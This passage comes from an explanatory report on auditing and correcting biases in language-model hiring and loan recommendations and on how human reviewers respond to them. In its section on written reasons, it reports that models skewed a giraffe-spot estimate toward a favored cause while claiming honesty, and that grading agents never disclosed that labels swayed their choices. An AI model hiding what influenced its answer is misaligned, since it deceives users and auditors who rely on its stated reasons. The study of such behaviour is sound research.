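### Relying on the model's written reasons

A manager reviewing a recommendation usually checks the reasons against the application, which can reveal an invented degree or a miscalculated debt ratio. But as Roy and colleagues point out, reasons that agree with both the résumé and the decision may not reflect what produced the decision. Both explanations of the janitor's loan pass this check because they describe his real income.

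Reasoning models do not necessarily mention more of the factors that influence their decisions than standard models do. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, with a standard model built on the same base. Each mentioned about 97% of the features that significantly affected its loan decisions, and each had three unstated factors. The unmentioned 3% included race in both models.

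A model can also mention a feature without disclosing its influence. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's likely ethnicity. It counted minority status as an advantage in admissions but called such details irrelevant in lending. The search treats both remarks as citations, so it would drop ethnicity even if a model called it irrelevant and then gave it weight. That explanation would mislead a reviewer more than silence would.

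*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) counts denials separately and tests newer models. In one task, a user asks for an estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet that will send money to a good or a bad cause, depending on whether the estimate exceeds a threshold. The researchers reversed the rule in half of the prompts, so an unbiased model's estimates would favor the good cause about 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored it in about 90% of answers, and GPT-5.6 in 58%. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million spots and revised this down to 36 million, just below the threshold of 40 million, while repeatedly writing that it was giving its honest estimate.

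Their scoring also accounts for the noise that weakens the 30% threshold. They estimate how many answers the bet must have changed, then assume that these include as many as possible of the answers in which the model admitted its influence. The remaining changed answers give a minimum for undisclosed influence. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often admitted aiming for the good cause, while much of the bias in the Claude models came with a denial.

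The giraffe question is artificial, and many of the effects in the study's other tasks are small. A grading task is closer to screening applicants. Two coding agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, picked the best of four answers to each question in a spreadsheet. One model had written all the answers, but a column attributed them at random to four different models. On mathematical proofs, the Claude agent chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. Neither agent told the user in any of 1,000 sessions that the labels had influenced its choices. A hiring spreadsheet might contain a similar column, such as the recruitment agency that referred each applicant.

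Older honesty tests may give false reassurance about current models. Many insert a hint about the right answer and check whether the model discloses using it, but Betley and colleagues note that recent models often ignore such hints, so there is no influence to disclose. They also found that final answers tend to disclose less than the reasoning behind them, and a manager may see only the final answer.

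A reviewer has to change a feature and rerun the application several times to find out whether that feature mattered. A lender that must give refused applicants an explanation has particular reason to do this before passing on the model's own explanation.

### Inferring the weight of each qualification

Even accurate reasons rarely show how much each one counted. A model's explanation may mention both experience and skills without indicating which counted more. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) inferred these weights from a model's scores. They used details from Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, to build 10,800 profiles of software developers, covering every combination of skills, experience, daily rate, reputation and other attributes. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each profile from 0 to 10 for its chance of being hired on each of 16 projects,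 for a total of 172,800 profile-project pairs.

Since every attribute varies independently of the others, a simple regression can separate their effects:

score = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here α is the score of a reference candidate who matches the project in every respect, each x is 1 if a candidate differs from the reference in a particular way, and β is the resulting change in the score. This formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores.

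| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
| --- | --- |
| One year of experience when the project asks for five | −2.25 |
| No completed projects or ratings on the platform | −1.2 |
| Distant skills (Angular instead of Node.js) | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work, but the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
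| More experience than required | +0.07 |
| Female or Arabic name | About 0 |

An employer can compare these weights with its own priorities. A developer with nine years of experience and distant skills loses 0.63 points (0.7 − 0.07), while one with the right skills and a single year of experience loses 2.25. The model therefore favors the more experienced developer, even if the employer would rather hire the one with the right skills.

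The penalty for a low daily rate would be easy to overlook. In one explanation, the model took a rate below the client's offer as a possible sign of limited experience. But the profiles state each candidate's experience, and the penalty remains when experience is held constant. A freelancer could therefore lose a job by offering a discount.

The near-zero average effects of names hide small differences between groups. Candidates with Arabic names lost 0.07 points less than those with European male names for lacking experience, and 0.07 points more for having no reputation on the platform. These differences largely cancel out, and both are tiny compared with the main penalties. In a second occupation, writing web content, female names lowered the average score.

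*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) looks for such preferences inside the model instead, by altering the internal numbers associated with particular attributes, much as Tripathy and Buckmann did with race. Changing the numbers for adaptability and collaboration significantly changed how likely the model was to hire a candidate, while hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender.

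Hoffmann and colleagues tested one model, now out of date, on invented profiles, and their method measures only the attributes they chose to vary. The weight of each attribute also depends on the decision format. When the model ranked three candidates instead of scoring them one at a time, skills became by far the most important attribute, experience and reputation mattered much less, and names and education gained weight.

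## How human reviewers respond to biased recommendations

A test of the model alone shows what it recommends, but in many companies a person makes the final decision. Suppose a screening model recommends a finalist 20 percentage points more often when she comes first in the list. List order changes her chances by the full 20 points if the recruiter accepts every recommendation, while the model's bias has no effect if the recruiter ignores it. A recruiter can also be biased in how they respond to recommendations from a model that has passed every test.

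Reviewers can go wrong by trusting a model too much or too little. Too much trust leads to automation bias, which the EU's AI Act names in its rules on human oversight. Researchers call the opposite mistake algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Frequent agreement with a model doesn't prove automation bias, because a good model is usually worth following.

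### Screening résumés with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues measured how closely people follow racially biased recommendations in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They recruited 528 US adults online to screen applicants for 16 occupations, half well paid (such as construction manager) and half poorly paid (such as housekeeper). In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. Three places can't be split evenly between two groups, so the researchers recorded which group got two.

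Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other three, they saw recommendations labelled as coming from an AI, although the researchers had set them in advance. Some were neutral, with one candidate recommended from each group. The moderately biased ones copied the rates at which three real language models had favoured White candidates, or reversed those rates. The severely biased ones always favoured one group. The table shows the results for the well-paid jobs.

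| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Chance that a participant favoured White candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed almost no racial preference unless the recommendations were biased, and when the bias was moderate, they followed it almost exactly. But the researchers had matched the four qualified résumés for quality, so participants had little reason to prefer anyone and may have used the advice to break ties. They also received a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for choosing carefully. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would pick a clearly worse candidate because a model recommended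 one. Still, real shortlists often contain similarly qualified candidates, and a model's own position and anchoring effects are strongest when candidates are close.

Participants who distrusted the advice were only partly protected from its bias. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4% when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against them. They may have resisted only the kind of bias they expected. A position effect would be even harder to notice, because it matches no familiar prejudice and a reviewer can't detect it from a single list.

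Some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates. This sorting task measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test first increased the selection of stereotype-defying candidates by up to 13%. The evidence is weak, however, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant and test scores did not predict participants' decisions.

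### Professionals with money at stake

Professionals who screen applicants may be harder to sway. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The applicants were other volunteers who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well.

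The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to receive no advice, advice from a "fair" algorithm that ignored gender and nationality, or advice from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The algorithms were random forests, a standard machine-learning method, rather than language models. Participants knew which kind of advice they had, and the researchers warned users of the generic algorithm that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

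Despite the warning, participants followed the generic algorithm as readily as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion.

The algorithms' advice influenced the professionals only weakly, but it still changed which candidates they favoured. Without advice, the professionals favoured women over men. The fair algorithm removed this preference, and the generic one turned it into a preference for men. The fair algorithm did not remove the bias based on nationality, so an employer can't assume that a fair model will lead to fair decisions.

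Several differences could explain the contrast with Wilson and colleagues' results. The professionals had a financial reason to think for themselves, and they had stated their preferences beforehand and seen them in a table. Their applicants also differed in education, income and interview scores. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered, so an employer can't assume its own recruiters will resemble either group.

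### When a model corrects people's biases, and when it adds one

Reviewers have cognitive biases too, and a model might reduce them. In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, tested this with four groups totalling 3,793 adults in the UK and US (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). The first group had no model. The second could choose to consult an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth had to consult a version that asked questions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

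The scenarios tested four biases in everyday choices. The sunk cost fallacy is letting money that has been spent and can't be recovered influence a decision. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. The other two were anchoring and the attraction effect, which BIT calls the decoy effect.

| Bias | What the scenario varied | Effect without the model | Effect when people had to consult it |
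| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk cost fallacy | Whether a club had prepaid $300 or $30 for a room, now that a better one was free | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Whether a taxi driver's usually more punctual route had just caused a missed flight | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Whether a question about daily US births mentioned 100 or 50,000 | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |
| Attraction effect | Whether a magazine also offered a clearly inferior subscription | 10 points | 30 points |

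The first three biases shrank, but the attraction effect grew. BIT measured the attraction effect as the drop in the share of people choosing the cheap online subscription when an inferior option, the decoy, was present. With the decoy present, the assistant correctly warned that it pushes people towards the expensive bundle, then called the bundle the most logical choice. Without the decoy, the assistant tended to steer people towards the cheap subscription. The model's advice therefore showed an attraction effect similar to the one Valkanova and Yordanov found in hiring recommendations, and the people who consulted the model followed its advice.

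The assistant's design also mattered. When access to the assistant was optional, only anchoring clearly decreased. The version that encouraged reflection did not significantly reduce any of the four biases, so the improvements seem to have come from the assistant's good answers rather than from slowing people down.

The improvements also did not appear to last. BIT took the assistant away and gave everyone new versions of two scenarios, about a cinema ticket and a gym membership. The groups did not differ significantly in the sunk cost fallacy or the attraction effect. BIT did not repeat the other two tests, so it is unknown whether those gains would have lasted.

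Uneven dropout weakens all of these comparisons. Among people who started, 94% of the group without a model finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the standard assistant and 65% of those with the reflective one. People who left differed from those who stayed, and under worst-case assumptions some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse. The anchoring result is also a poor guide to hiring or lending, because the assistant could supply the correct answer (about 9,900 babies are born in the US each day), whereas the right salary for an applicant can't be looked up.

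People can still show cognitive biases when they make choices through a chatbot. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people make choices through a chatbot that gave no advice, and found both framing and status quo biases. In some tasks, a more demanding conversation beforehand strengthened these biases.

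### Loan officers in the field

The most detailed evidence from real decisions comes from a small-business lender in China. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 of the lender's officers approved in 2024. For each application, the lender's software recommends whether to approve the loan and at what amount, interest rate and term. An officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The software uses machine-learning methods such as gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), not a language model.

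The officers lent more than the software recommended (an average of 161,846 yuan, compared with 126,947), at lower interest rates and for longer terms. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the lender had followed the software. But the officers' changes reduced the value of about 43% of the loans.

Officers did better when they recorded information that the software lacked, such as whether a borrower's family would help or why the borrower faced a lawsuit. They did worse during peak hours, with borrowers from their own home town, and when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. In July 2024 the lender began explicitly counting loan quality in officers' performance reviews. The change made their extra information more valuable and reduced the harm from personal ties and approval targets, but increased the harm from fatigue and algorithm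 aversion.

To estimate the officers' contribution, Chen and colleagues had to guess what each loan would have earned on the software's terms. They assumed that the borrower would have been just as likely to default. Most of the difference in profit comes from the size of the loans. The data exclude applicants whom the lender refused, so they can't show whether officers helped or harmed people at the approval stage.

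Other field experiments help explain when human judgment improves lending decisions. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared algorithmic and human underwriting of car loans, and the algorithm earned 10.2% more profit with 6.8% lower default rates. The experiment did not test human review of the algorithm's recommendations, but it suggests that a lender gains little from officers who simply substitute their own judgment. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) tested humans and an algorithm working together on loan evaluations. The algorithm is very unlikely to have been a language model, since the journal's manuscript number dates from 2022.

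In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that the algorithm was highly accurate and that the gains came from correcting a small number of mistakes. Officers who could see the factors behind a recommendation overrode it about as often as those who couldn't, but they chose their cases better, mostly picking those in which the stated factors seemed to contradict each other. Their choices reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. Decisions got worse when officers disagreed with the algorithm too often.

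Simple arithmetic shows why overrides have to be selective. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 loan files. An officer who overrides 20% of its recommendations at random corrects 20 mistakes and spoils 180 good decisions, so accuracy falls from 90% to 74%. One who overrides 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones corrects 60 and spoils 45, which raises accuracy to 91.5%. In general, review improves accuracy only if

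override rate on wrong advice / override rate on right advice > share right / share wrong

For this model the threshold is 90/10, so the officer improves on it only if they are more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. The threshold is higher for more accurate models, which makes them harder for a reviewer to improve on.

It is unclear whether these results apply to language models. A fluent explanation may be more persuasive than a score, and the janitor's two loan decisions show that an explanation can sound reasonable whichever decision it supports. Su (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a trial that gives a random group of loan officers an assistant built on general-purpose AI models. The trial is scheduled to run until September 2026.

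### The case for keeping a reviewer

The best argument for human review is that people can find out things that are not in the file, as the Chinese loan officers did. A person can also take responsibility for a decision and hear an applicant's objection. Wilson and colleagues favour keeping people in the process for such reasons, despite their own results. Critics' fears that reviewers will override AI needlessly may be exaggerated in some settings. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found that bankers at a large European savings bank who had the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not override it inefficiently.

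But these benefits depend on whether reviewers can recognise bad advice and have a reason to act on it. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a researchers' opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, mentions British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistakes. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

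Incentives can stop reviewers from looking for bias. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the software when an explanation revealed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for the software's predictions but avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations appeared purely financial. If a lender rewards officers only for repayment, they may therefore leave the explanations unread.

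### Auditing the model and the reviewers together

A joint audit measures how much of a model's bias survives review. The auditor takes a set of past applications and randomly assigns reviewers to three groups, which receive no advice, sound advice, or advice with a planted bias. All three groups decide on the same applications. The comparison between sound and biased advice shows how much of the bias gets through:

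pass-through = change in final decisions / change in recommendations

Suppose a model recommends approving 60% of loan files, but only 40% when the auditor adds an irrelevant low score from an earlier stage to its prompt. If reviewers approve 58% of the files with the original recommendations and 46% with the biased ones, their approvals fall by 12 points while the model's fall by 20. The pass-through is 12/20, or 0.6, so review has removed 40% of the bias. In Wilson and colleagues' study, severe bias towards White candidates for well-paid jobs moved recommendations by 50 points from neutral and decisions by about 42, a pass-through of 0.83.

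The group of reviewers who get no advice shows whether the model helps at all, and whether reviewers already have the same bias. If little of the model's bias reaches reviewers' decisions, they could be ignoring everything it recommends rather than catching the biased advice. To check, the auditor includes some applications with a known right answer, such as résumés that differ only by a required qualification, and compares how often reviewers override right and wrong advice.

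When testing for position effects, the auditor should shuffle the list of candidates again before showing it to the reviewer. If the reviewer sees the candidates in the order given to the model, the reviewer's own preference for the first in the list will look like following the model's recommendation.

The number of reviewers matters more than the number of decisions, since one person's habits affect every file that person handles. If approval rates typically vary by 10 points from one reviewer to another, 30 reviewers per group give the difference between two groups a standard error of

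√(10²/30 + 10²/30) = 2.6 points

The 12-point shift in the example would then be more than four times its standard error. An employer with fewer reviewers can give each one several kinds of advice in random order, as Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) planned to do with loan officers in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but a reviewer who notices a planted error may distrust the sound advice that follows.

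The planted bias should be about as large as the one that paired tests found in the model, because people may respond differently to a more obvious one. Reviewers should also have their usual workload, time limits and bonuses, since these can change how they treat advice. The auditor should use past applications, so that no planted error affects a real applicant, and should tell the reviewers about the errors afterwards.

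## Corrections and whether they hold up when retested

Human reviewers catch only part of a model's bias, so employers and lenders also try to correct its recommendations before anyone reads them. They can reword the prompt, change the procedure (for example, by repeating each comparison in a different order), have a second model check the first, or alter the model. Any of these can reduce one bias but strengthen another or make decisions less accurate.

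### Warning the model

*CogBias* tested warnings and changes to a model's internals on the same biases. The researchers sorted the biases into four groups and tested three models, now out of date, with an existing set of questions for each group. The table shows how the models behaved before any correction.

| Group | Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
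| Judgment (anchoring, framing and others) | Average shift caused by the misleading feature, in points out of 100 | −4.3 | −7.7 | −2.7 |
| Information processing | Choices between two texts that depended on their order | 30% | 56% | 66% |
| Social stereotypes | Ambiguous questions correctly answered "cannot be determined" | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| Response habits | Opinion questions on which the model chose the first option (chance is 36.8%) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

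The judgment figures are averages over 30 biases, so shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. The researchers also found that 19.8% of cases moved by more than 10 points.

They then added short instructions, for example to think carefully and use only objective facts. On the opinion questions, position independence rose by 40.5 percentage points. The formula for this score is

position independence = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

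where p is the share of questions on which the model picks the first option. At the average of 78% the score is 0.44, so the increase would bring it to about 0.84.

The instruction may explain only part of this. In the published example, the corrected question also reorders the options. If a model picks "get better" because of its meaning, moving that option from first place to third lowers p even without a warning. The formula also fits these questions poorly, since a model that picked at random would score only 0.74.

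The comparisons between two texts are more relevant to an employer than the opinion questions, because they are closer to a choice between two applicants. Telling the models that the order of the texts was random and irrelevant made almost no difference in these comparisons. Position independence fell by 0.9 points and accuracy by 1.1.

On the judgment questions, the warning instructions lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, where an answer counts as accurate if it matches the one the model gave without the misleading feature. The effect varied widely by bias. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3% for framing but fell from 57.9% to 44.6% for the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the assessment of others. If only one of the two versions of each question carried the warning, the drop may show that the warning itself changed the answers, rather than that the bias grew. An auditor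 can avoid this ambiguity by adding the warning to both versions.

Other tests of warnings also had mixed results. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed its racial gap in mortgage approvals. But when Echterhoff and colleagues told GPT-4 to be mindful of cognitive bias, the gap between its admission rates under the "admit" and "reject" wordings grew from 40.5 to 47 percentage points.

More detailed advice can make models' answers less rational. Bini and colleagues asked 12 models to think like a rational investor, which raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 on questions about beliefs. For three questions about risk, they also added a summary of common human mistakes and an instruction to avoid them, and the share of rational answers fell by about 29 points.

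### Having the model rewrite the prompt

A model can also remove misleading material by rewriting the prompt so that it would not bias a reviewer, then answering the new version. Echterhoff and colleagues called this method self-help. After rewriting, GPT-4 admitted 27.0% of students under the "admit" wording and 28.0% under the "reject" wording, so its framing gap almost disappeared.

The older GPT-3.5 benefited less. Its framing gap shrank from 16.5 points to 8 and reversed direction. In a separate test of how often it called women and men good at maths, the same method widened the gap from 8.5 points to 15. Showing the models examples of good and bad decisions was even riskier. Given one example of each, the smaller Llama 2 admitted 54.2% of students when asked whether to admit them and none when asked whether to reject them.

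Rewriting the question can't remove the influence of earlier decisions in the same conversation. To correct for this influence, Echterhoff and colleagues showed each model all the students with its own decisions and let it change any that might be biased. GPT-4 changed 17.5% of them, and the two Llama 2 models changed 40% and 52%. The invented students had no correct outcomes, so no one can tell how many of these changes were improvements.

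In *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025) developed a more thorough version for prompts with several biases. The model splits the prompt into sentences, marks those that seem biased, names the type of bias and rewrites the marked sentences. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing more to correct.

In their finance test, models judged whether statements from US Federal Reserve meetings favoured tighter or looser monetary policy. The researchers added sentences to the prompts that pushed the models towards the wrong answer, such as a claim that most people had chosen it. The table shows accuracy when a prompt contained several such sentences.

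| Model | No correction | Warning | Self-help | Adaptive method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 50% | 88% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 45.6% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8% | 83.8% | 77.4% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8% | 71.2% | 82.2% | 83.2% |

The adaptive method did best for all four models. Self-help was less dependable. It lowered Llama 3.1 70B's average accuracy across prompts with one bias and prompts with several from 83.5% to 81.2%.

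These gains are impressive, but every planted sentence in the test pointed to the wrong answer, so deleting it could only help. In a loan file, a sentence saying that three similar borrowers defaulted could be an anchor or useful evidence. A lender should therefore also test files in which a suspicious-looking sentence is relevant, and check that the rewritten version keeps it.

### Averaging over orders

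Changing the procedure corrects for list order more reliably. Suppose a model compares Dana with Eli and chooses Dana 80% of the time when she is listed second and 40% when she is listed first. Running the comparison in both orders and averaging the results gives her 60%, but requires two runs instead of one.

The position effect cancels out because being second adds 20 points to Dana's average and being first subtracts 20. This works for an effect of any size, as long as each candidate appears equally often in each position.

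The outcome is still uncertain with one run in each order. Dana wins both runs 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4) and loses both 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6). The runs disagree in the other 56% of cases. If the employer settles these with a coin toss, Dana gets the job 60% of the time, so repeating the whole procedure with the same two applications could give the job to Eli.

More runs would measure the model's preference more precisely. With n runs in each order, the standard error of Dana's average is

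√((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 4n)

With ten runs in each order, this is 10 points, so the employer couldn't distinguish 60% from an even split. With 100 in each order, it is about 3 points. Even then, the employer would know only that the model picks Dana slightly more often, not that she is the better candidate. Two runs are still useful, because if they disagree, the choice is close and a person should look at it.

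### Scoring candidates singly or redesigning the list

The cost of averaging rises quickly with long lists. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, used records from a recruitment platform where the average résumé has 1,214 tokens and the average job advertisement 352. Ignoring the instructions, the model has to read this much to assess 15 candidates:

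| Procedure | Calculation | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One list | 352 + 15 × 1,214 | 18,562 |
| Each candidate separately | 15 × (352 + 1,214) | 23,490 |
| One list in two orders | 2 × 18,562 | 37,124 |

Scoring candidates separately costs about a quarter more than scoring them in a single list, and much less than scoring the list in two different orders. It removes both the position effect and the attraction effect, but the model can no longer compare the candidates. Separate scores also have their own faults, such as responding too little to missing qualifications.

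Du and Liu tried to reduce the influence of résumé order without losing the comparison between candidates. They changed how an open model processes the list of résumés and then trained it on recruiters' past choices. Most tokens in a résumé can draw information only from that résumé. The first ten tokens of each résumé can draw on the whole prompt, which lets the model compare candidates. The model also treats every résumé as if it came directly after the job advertisement, so the last résumé is no further from the advertisement than the first.

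Du and Liu also correct the model's output. Each candidate has a letter, and the model may favour certain letters or positions regardless of which candidate is there. Du and Liu measure the average probability the model gives each letter over 100 sample lists, then divide each candidate's probability by the average for their letter. Suppose candidate A gets 12% and candidate F gets 10%, but the sample averages are 10% for A and 5% for F. The corrected scores are 1.2 for A and 2.0 for F, so F moves ahead.

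This correction needs no extra runs for each new list, but it assumes that the bias is the same whoever is on the list. In the small models that Yin and colleagues tested, the bias depended on the candidates' quality, so a single correction could be too large for some lists and too small for others.

The full system put the right résumé first about 13% more often than a model trained to score candidates one at a time. The task was easier than real shortlisting because each list contained one résumé that recruiters had approved for the job and 14 drawn at random from the rest. A model trained on these approvals could also learn the recruiters' biases.

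Du and Liu propose another step that uses the position effect instead of removing it. Software first sorts the résumés by their similarity to the job advertisement, so that likely matches come early, where many models favour them. This may raise average accuracy, but a strong applicant who describes the same skills in different words would be placed later in the list, and the position effect would then put them at a further disadvantage.

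### Using a second model as a checker

A second model can review the first one's reasoning before the decision is final. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B answer exam questions that contained a misleading cue, such as a claim that experts recommended a particular option. A second model then received the question and Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer. The researchers did not warn the second model that the prompt might contain a bias.

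The table gives the accuracy of the final answer for each type of cue.

| Checker | Majority opinion | Expert endorsement | Irrelevant detail | User's own opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5% | 62.0% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 71.5% |

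GPT-4o was the best checker for three of the four types of cue, and GLM-5 was the best for the fourth, sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). A model that resists a bias may still be a bad checker. Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of the majority-opinion questions correctly on its own, but when it checked Qwen's work, only 40% of the final answers were correct. Qwen had been right 83% of the time, so the review must have changed many correct answers to wrong ones.

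Wang and colleagues used half the questions to choose a checker for each bias and the other half to test the choice. Average accuracy was 88.4% with the chosen checkers, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o checked everything and 80.5% without a checker. Nearly all the gain over using no checker came from two cues, expert endorsements and user opinions. For the other two cues, accuracy was no higher with the chosen checker than without one.

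The method requires the employer to know in advance which bias a prompt contains, and it roughly doubles the response time. Replacing the first model might be simpler. Kimi-K2.5 alone averaged 88.6% on the four types of cue, about the same as the best combination of two models. A checker makes more sense for an employer that can't change its main model. The employer would still have to test possible checkers on its own applications, because their ranking also changed with the task. When the models judged which of two texts people would prefer, GPT-4o was a better check on sycophancy than GLM-5.

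### Changing the model's internal activations

With an open model, a developer can intervene in the calculations that produce the answer. The *CogBias* researchers gave Llama and Qwen pairs of prompts, one encouraging a biased habit and one discouraging it. As Tripathy and Buckmann had done with names, they calculated the average difference in the model's internal numbers (activations). They then subtracted a multiple of it while the model answered new questions:

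h′ = h − αv

Here h is the set of internal numbers at one layer, v is the average difference, and α is the strength of the change. This technique is called activation steering. The researchers tried 31 strengths at each of three layers and report that the best settings reduced bias by 26% to 32%.

They also report almost no loss of general ability in Llama, but they measured this with much weaker steering than the strengths of 1.6 to 3.0 needed for the larger bias reductions. At a strength of 0.1, Llama's average score on 25 standard tests fell by less than one point, but bias fell by only 5% to 9%. An early trial with ten very easy questions, such as the capital of France, suggests that stronger steering can do much more damage, as accuracy dropped from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5.

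Qwen's results depended on the type of bias. Weak steering against stereotypes and response habits reduced bias by about 15% and lowered general ability by about one point or less. Steering against judgment biases lowered general ability by 19 points on average, and by 50.5 points on a test of medical knowledge. Steering against information-processing biases lowered it by 10.8 points on average.

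The steering may not target bias. When the researchers replaced the steering direction v with random directions of the same size, bias fell by a similar amount, and none of the eight comparisons showed a significant difference. Disturbing the model in almost any direction seems to reduce the measured bias, perhaps because the answers then depend less on everything in the prompt, including the relevant facts.

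The reductions held up on question templates that the researchers had excluded when calculating v. But the directions for Llama and Qwen had almost nothing in common, so a developer would have to calculate new ones for each model. Customers of closed models usually can't use the technique because they have no access to the activations.

### Whether larger or newer models are less biased

The next model may not solve the problem for an employer. Bini and colleagues found that newer models had improved on classic questions about beliefs but not on those about preferences, and the same split appeared in two experiments closer to financial decisions.

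In the first test, models saw a chart of a fluctuating number and predicted its next values. The larger models' forecasts for the next step were close to rational, while the smaller models expected past movements to persist too long. But the larger models made the same mistake when they forecast five steps ahead. In the second test, models saw share-price charts and decided how much to invest. Visually striking price movements, which also influence people, influenced the larger models more than the smaller ones.

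A loan decision involves both belief and preference. Estimating the chance of repayment is a matter of belief, and deciding how much risk to accept is a matter of preference. A newer model could therefore estimate repayment more accurately and still make a worse decision about the loan.

The evidence on model size is weaker than it looks because Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either. Results also varied by developer. Gemini models were 22.9 points less likely than GPT models to answer preference questions rationally, and Llama models were 25 points less likely to answer belief questions rationally.

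These models are old, but Kraishan found anchoring in newer ones, and Vohra and Ravikiran still found a position effect. Size alone doesn't remove the effect of list order. Du and Liu found that GLM-4, with more than 100 billion parameters, was still quite sensitive to where the right résumé appeared in the list.

### What a retest must include

A lender should set aside some of its files before it tries any correction. If it tests ten prompts on the same files and keeps the best, part of the improvement will be luck, and it can measure how much only by testing that prompt on the files it set aside. Those files should include new wordings and new misleading features, because a correction may work only on the examples used to design it. The lender should run both versions of each file with and without the correction, and repeat some runs to measure noise.

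The retest also has to measure accuracy, since a model that refuses everyone has no framing gap. The lender can use files whose outcome its policy clearly determines, and an employer can use résumés that differ only in a required qualification. Small losses in accuracy are hard to detect. Suppose that, across 500 files, a correction makes 30 right decisions wrong and 20 wrong ones right. Accuracy falls by two points, but McNemar's statistic is (30 − 20)²/50 = 2, below the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. With 1,000 files and the same rates, the statistic would be 4, above the threshold.

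Auditors should check demographic gaps separately before and after a correction, even one unrelated to race or sex. Self-help reduced GPT-3.5's framing gap but widened its gap between women and men, and Priest's plain-style rewriting of complaints reversed the age and education gaps in one system. Auditors should use both impact ratios and paired tests with names. They should also check for other cognitive biases, since removing one may strengthen another.

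The lender should repeat the whole retest after every update to the main model, the checker or the rewriting model, because any of these updates can undo a correction even if the prompt stays the same. If the supplier allows it, the lender can stay on a fixed version until the new one has passed. The lender should also keep the test files private and replace some of them each time, because files it has used to choose a correction are no longer unseen.

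## What laws and standards require to be tested

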